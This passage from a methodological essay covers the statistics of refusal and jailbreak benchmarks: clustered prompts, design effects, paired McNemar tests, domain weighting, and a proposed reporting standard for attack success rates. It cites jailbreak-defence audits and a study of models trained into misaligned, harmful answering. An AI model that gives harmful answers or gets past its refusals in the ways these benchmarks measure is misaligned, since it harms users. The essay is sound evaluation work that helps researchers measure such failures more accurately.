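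ClearHarm also aims to exclude dual-use requests, where the same information would serve a legitimate purpose. Such a narrow benchmark gives all other domains a weight of zero. This is sensible for a claim about weapons, but it leaves fraud and self-harm untested, so a claim about refusal in general needs a broad benchmark.

The narrower focus doesn't make the prompts independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest the categories and then write the examples in the same conversation, and they asked for a similar mix of sentence structures in each category. The similar mix helps comparisons between categories, but prompts from one conversation may well repeat the same few ideas. If the five categories were equal in size and ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 2.7 and the effective sample size about 65. With only five categories, an analyst should treat them as fixed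 and cluster by request family.

Models do not necessarily refuse prompts about grave harms more reliably than other harmful prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues found ClearHarm harder to attack than three other benchmarks, including StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, whereas *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports higher attack success rates on ClearHarm's first 50 prompts than on HarmBench. Both findings can be right because the two studies compare ClearHarm with different benchmarks.

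### What equal weights cost

Giving every domain the same weight increases the influence of prompts in small domains. In the cybercrime example, one changed answer in a small domain moves the domain-averaged rate by one percentage point, 11 times as much as one changed answer in cybercrime. The same change moves the pooled rate by half a point.

Whether this makes the estimate less precise depends on ρ. If domain gaps vary at random, independently of domain size, both averages estimate the same quantity and their effective sample sizes can be compared. For these domain sizes, the effective sample size is 200/(1 + 64ρ) for the pooled gap and 110/(1 + 10ρ) for the domain-averaged gap.

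| ρ | Effective sample size, pooled gap | Effective sample size, domain-averaged gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 122 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 48 | 73 |
| 0.15 | 19 | 44 |

Equal weighting reduces the effective sample size by almost half when ρ = 0, but it is more precise once ρ exceeds about 0.018. For a claim limited to these ten domains, sampling domains adds no variation and equal weighting is less precise, with a standard error of 4.5 points instead of 3.7.

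MacKinnon discusses a similar regression adjustment that weights every cluster equally. He thinks it might work well for the sample in which one cluster held over half the data, but it would be inefficient for the sample with one tiny cluster, whose ten observations would count as much as 500 others. He advises against applying such weights mechanically, since researchers know little about how well they work.

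Benchmark designers can make the pooled and domain-averaged rates equal by giving every domain the same number of prompts, as Xie and colleagues did with ten prompts in each SORRY-Bench category. If they want to weight domains unequally, they can choose the number of prompts in each domain to match. When the domains are fixed and the prompts within them are independent, the estimate is most precise if each domain's number of prompts is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its paired differences. A domain with half the total weight should then have roughly half the prompts, and that share reflects a decision about what to measure.

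The analyst should choose the weights before seeing any outcomes and save them with the domain labels. Otherwise, someone could report the pooled gap of 11 points to make B look dangerous, or the domain-averaged gap of 2 to make it look safe, and find a respectable reason for either choice afterwards. The analyst must also fix the domain definitions at the same time, because splitting cybercrime into 11 domains of ten prompts would raise the domain-averaged gap from 2 to 11 points without changing any answers.

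## Reporting results from clustered prompts

Most papers on jailbreaks report attack success rates without any statistical test. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 papers on language model safety, including the ones that introduced AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They found that four (10%) used statistical methods, and only two (5%) applied them to attack success rates. The other two applied them to agreement between annotators and leaks of private data.

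Even 5% is an overestimate, because Machado and colleagues describe the remaining two papers as reporting precision and recall. These measure how accurately a classifier sorts cases, not how much an attack success rate would vary with other prompts. By that description, none of the 40 papers tested a difference between two attack success rates.

The survey reports such tests on all 520 AdvBench prompts. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and the scores under different instructions were compared with the Mann-Whitney test, which assumes two separate sets of independent observations. The test does not account for the pairing of responses to the same prompt, and this omission usually makes p-values too high. It also does not account for the near-copies in AdvBench, which usually makes p-values too low. For Llama 2, the attack success rate was 22% with a safety instruction and 31% without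 it, with a reported p-value of 0.01. A design effect of 1.9, which corresponds to clusters of ten with ρ = 0.1, would by itself raise that p-value to about 0.06. Clustering does not cast doubt on the largest differences in the study, such as a fall from 96% to 0% after one change to the instructions.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy were more explicit about their method in *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026). They tested six defences on six open-weight models, mostly with a set of 100 jailbreak prompts. They write that their tests "treat prompts as independent and are therefore unpaired", and that they made no correction for examining 30 combinations of model and defence, so readers know what to adjust for. But independence between prompts doesn't justify ignoring pairing, because each prompt's outcomes with and without a defence still form a pair. The independence is also doubtful, since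 some of the prompts come from a known family of templates.

The pairing could matter a great deal. Phi-4, one of the six models, answered 24 of the 100 prompts without a defence and 38 with a defence called SmoothLLM. If the 38 include all of the 24, the outcomes differ on 14 prompts, all in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.0002. If the two groups don't overlap, the outcomes differ on 62 prompts, split 38 to 24, and p ≈ 0.08. Distinguishing these cases requires the prompt-level records, which Pratap and colleagues released.

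Their audit also includes an interval calculated as if repeated tests of the same prompt were independent. A defence called Erase-and-Check removes text from the end of a prompt and screens what remains. In one group of 283 records, it missed a jailbreak in 91, or 32% (95% interval 27% to 38%). But the defence ran at three settings on each prompt, and the overall success rate was identical at all three. If every prompt had the same result at all three settings, there would be only about 94 independent results, and the interval would run from 24% to 42%.

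### Two denominators for one harm rate

Kaur did a preliminary review of nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The documents gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials for only one result. None described the dependence structure, meaning which outcomes tend to occur together and how strongly. The newest document dates from May 2025, so the review covers practice up to then and leaves out the system cards of 2026.

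One of the nine, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses to each prompt. The rate per prompt, 1.2%, measures what share of requests can produce a harmful response within five tries, which matters when a user keeps asking. The rate per response measures how often a single answer is harmful.

The card's figures put only loose limits on the rate of harmful responses. If a prompt was counted as harmful when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%.

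A margin of error can hide a similar question. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that violated Anthropic's policies, with a margin of ±0.29 points. The rate was 98.45% (±0.46) with standard thinking and 99.06% (±0.36) with extended thinking. The overall margin matches the result of treating the two modes as independent samples:

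√(0.46² + 0.36²) / 2 = 0.29.

If Anthropic gave both modes the same prompts, a model that failed on a prompt in one mode would probably fail on it in the other, and the margin of error for new prompts would be larger. It could reach 0.41 points if results in the two modes were perfectly correlated. Clusters of similar prompts could widen it further. The correction might be small, but it could still matter because the differences between recent models are also small.

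### Listing responses beside distinct prompts

Listing the number of prompts beside the number of responses is a simple way to show how much evidence a study has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) does this. The paper examines why training a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers in others. It studies misalignment rather than refusal bypass, but its data also consist of many responses to few prompts.

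| Experiment | Judged responses | Distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First step of training | 5,200 | 8 |
| Interventions on the model | 2,100 | 83 |
| Mixtures of training domains, per trained model | 670 | 52 |

A second table in the paper lists the unit used for each statistic and marks the few results that don't use the usual unit. The units matter because the three experiments define a distinct prompt in slightly different ways, so their counts can't be added together.

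The right-hand column can change an interval a lot. One model gave misaligned answers in 26.9% of its 670 responses. Nadaf calculated the 95% interval as if there were 52 observations, which gave 17% to 40%. Using all 670 would have given 24% to 30%. The wider interval is deliberately cautious because it counts all responses to one prompt as a single observation. A cluster bootstrap would have been better, but the individual judgments for that experiment no longer existed.

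In another experiment, whether a result was significant at the usual 0.05 level depended on the unit of analysis. A restriction on training reduced misalignment with a one-sided p-value of 0.033 when Nadaf counted 195 separate test items, and 0.052 when he grouped them into 75 prompts. The grouped analysis gave a larger but less certain estimate of the effect.

Even the basic rate depends on how responses are weighted and which ones are included. For one set of 700 responses, the misalignment rate was 45.4% when each prompt had equal weight and 50.4% when each response did. Both figures exclude answers on topics close to the training data, and including those answers raised the second figure to 58.3%. A rate is therefore hard to compare with others unless the report states its weighting and exclusions.

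Clustering also affects claims that two models are equally safe. In a July 2026 summary of tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model "performs comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 across several kinds of safety evaluation. To support such a claim, an evaluator needs an interval for the difference that contains only values small enough not to matter. An interval that ignores clustering is too narrow, so it can support the claim when it should not. Nadaf tested whether an effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The interval stayed within that limit when he counted test items but not when he counted prompts, so he withdrew the claim that the effect was negligible.

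Reporting a clustered interval doesn't always weaken a finding. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) tested how well language models imitate survey respondents. Each group of 500 simulated respondents used at most 120 distinct prompts, because many respondents had identical demographic descriptions. An appendix compares intervals from resampling respondents with intervals from resampling prompts. The intervals from resampling prompts were typically 2.27 times as wide, but all twenty still excluded zero. Reporting both shows that the conclusions did not depend on treating respondents as independent.

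### A reporting standard for paired comparisons

The following items would let a reader judge a comparison of refusal under two conditions and repeat the main checks.

| Item to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The claim, including which prompts and domains it covers | It determines which clusters are a source of error |
| The unit of analysis | It determines what the denominator counts |
| Numbers of prompts, request families and domains | They limit how much independent evidence there can be |
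| Cluster sizes | One large cluster can outweigh many small ones |
| The grouping rule and when the analyst fixed it | Others can repeat the grouping and see that it came before the results |
| ρ of the paired differences, or an assumed upper bound | The ρ of one model's scores may be very different |
| The design effect | It shows how much precision clustering costs |
| Naive and clustered intervals for the gap | Comparing them shows how much the conclusion depends on the grouping |
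| Four outcome counts for each domain | They allow a paired test in each domain and any weighting of the domains |
| The pooled and domain-averaged gaps | A large difference between them means that the mix of domains matters |
| The gap without the largest domain | It shows whether the result extends beyond that domain |
| The correction for testing many domains | Some domains will probably differ by chance |
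| Outcomes for each prompt, with cluster labels | Other researchers can try a different grouping |

The unit of analysis needs particular care when a human tester or another model adapts its requests as it goes. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first.

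The four counts for a domain are the numbers of prompts that the model answered under both conditions, only under A, only under B, and under neither. Two rates per domain are not enough, as the Phi-4 example showed. The four counts don't show how outcomes cluster within a domain, so the list also includes outcomes for each prompt.

Holm's method is a common correction for multiple tests. With ten domains, the analyst multiplies the smallest p-value by 10, the next smallest by 9, and so on, and stops declaring differences at the first result above 0.05. Nadaf applies the correction to any "set of tests among which one could have chosen a winner". A test of a single domain that the analyst named in advance doesn't belong to such a set.

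Researchers can publish outcomes for each prompt without publishing harmful text. A file with an anonymous prompt number, a family, a domain and the two outcomes is enough to repeat every test on the list. Owners of private benchmarks, who keep their prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, can publish the same file. Pratap and colleagues published their prompts but withheld the harmful responses. Without the prompts and responses, though, outsiders can't check the grouping or the judge's decisions.

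### Existing templates and software

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting that a model produced no harmful responses in some category. It shares several items with the list above, including the unit of analysis, the number of trials, ρ and the effective sample size. It also includes the smallest effect the test could reliably detect and the test's success rate on a model known to have the harmful capability. That success rate is valuable when no harmful responses are found, because a test that never finds anything provides no evidence of safety.

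But the template has a flaw that could hide clustering between prompts. It defines m as the number of responses per prompt and calculates the effective sample size as n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With one response per prompt, m is 1 and the effective sample size is always n, even if the benchmark consists of ten rewordings of each request. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaur correctly defines m as the average cluster size. A developer who uses the template should use that definition, or report the responses per prompt and the prompts per family separately.

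Miller's suggested table for comparing two models is much shorter, with columns for the difference in scores, its standard error, a 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. It suits a main results table because it puts the paired difference first. A clustered benchmark needs at least two more columns, for the number of clusters and the share of prompts in the largest one. Without them, the table would look much the same whether the 11-point gap came from five domains or only from cybercrime.

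Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, can compute a clustered standard error if the analyst specifies which label identifies each prompt's cluster. The analyst still has to create that label and decide whether to cluster by family or by domain.

### A sample results paragraph

For the benchmark dominated by cybercrime, a typical summary would read, "The attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 29.5% (n = 200, p = 0.003)." Every number is correct, but most readers would conclude that condition B weakens refusals in general. The fuller version below assumes that the 200 prompts form 50 request families and that the analysts chose a cautious value of ρ before the run.

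> The model answered more harmful cybercrime requests under condition B than under condition A. The benchmark has 200 prompts in 50 request families and ten domains, with 110 prompts on cybercrime and ten in each other domain. The model gave one response per prompt under each condition. It answered 37 prompts under A and 59 under B, a pooled gap of 11 percentage points. The 95% interval is 4 to 18 points if all prompts are independent, and 1 to 21 points with a design effect of 1.9 for request families (average size 4, assumed ρ = 0.3). The remaining intervals use the same design effect. In cybercrime, the domain chosen for a separate test in the analysis plan, the gap was 20 points (6 to 34). In the other nine domains combined it was 0 points (−13 to 13). The domain-averaged gap was 2 points (−10 to 14). These intervals apply to new prompts from the same ten domains. The results do not support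 a claim about other domains, because a jackknife by domain gives p = 0.33 and the entire net difference comes from cybercrime. The accompanying data file lists the family, domain and both outcomes for every prompt.

The paragraph begins with the claim the data support best. It also gives an interval for the nine smaller domains, because B could be more than ten points worse there and reporting "no difference" would be misleading. The counts for each domain would go in a table beside it.

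### Length, uncertain correlations and later regrouping

Most of these details can go in an appendix or a data file when space is short, as in a system card with dozens of evaluations. In the main text, readers mainly need the claim, the gap, the clustered interval, the number of clusters and a warning if one domain produces the result. Few of the items require new experiments, since the evaluator already has the prompts and their outcomes. The main extra work is grouping the prompts, which an evaluator who reuses a benchmark has to do only once.

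Estimates of ρ are unreliable when there are few clusters. In the version of the example with ten equal domains, the data are compatible with any ρ from 0 to about 0.3, so the design effect could be anywhere from 1 to more than 6. Reporting "ρ = 0.05" without this range would make the estimate look more precise than it is, but omitting ρ amounts to assuming that it is zero, the low end of the range.

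The analyst can instead report how large ρ would have to be to change the conclusion. McNemar's statistic for the 200 prompts is 8.64, and the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, so the result remains significant for any design effect up to 8.64/3.84 = 2.25. Setting the design effect to 2.25 in its formula and solving for ρ gives the largest ρ at which the result remains significant.

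| Clusters | Largest ρ at which the gap stays significant |
|---|---|
| 50 request families of 4 | 0.42 |
| Ten domains of 20 | 0.07 |
| One domain of 110 and nine of 10 | 0.02 |

A reader who doubts that rewordings have a ρ above 0.42 can accept the result for new prompts from the same domains. The other two rows show that even a small correlation within domains would undermine a claim about other domains. These limits rely on the normal approximation, so with ten domains the true limits are even lower.

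The last objection is that clustering gives analysts another way to get the result they want. In the equal-domain example, p is 0.003 with separate prompts, about 0.03 with prompts clustered by family, and 0.066 with prompts clustered by domain. An analyst could therefore cluster by domain to call an unwelcome finding inconclusive, or keep the prompts separate to support a welcome one. Ignoring clusters doesn't remove this choice, because it treats every prompt as its own cluster.

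Stating the claim first removes much of the analyst's freedom in choosing how to group prompts, because the claim determines whether to cluster by family or by domain. The analyst can then publish the grouping file before running the models, or publish a hash of it if the prompts are private. Deciding which prompts belong in one family still takes some judgement, but critics can use the prompt-level data to try another grouping.
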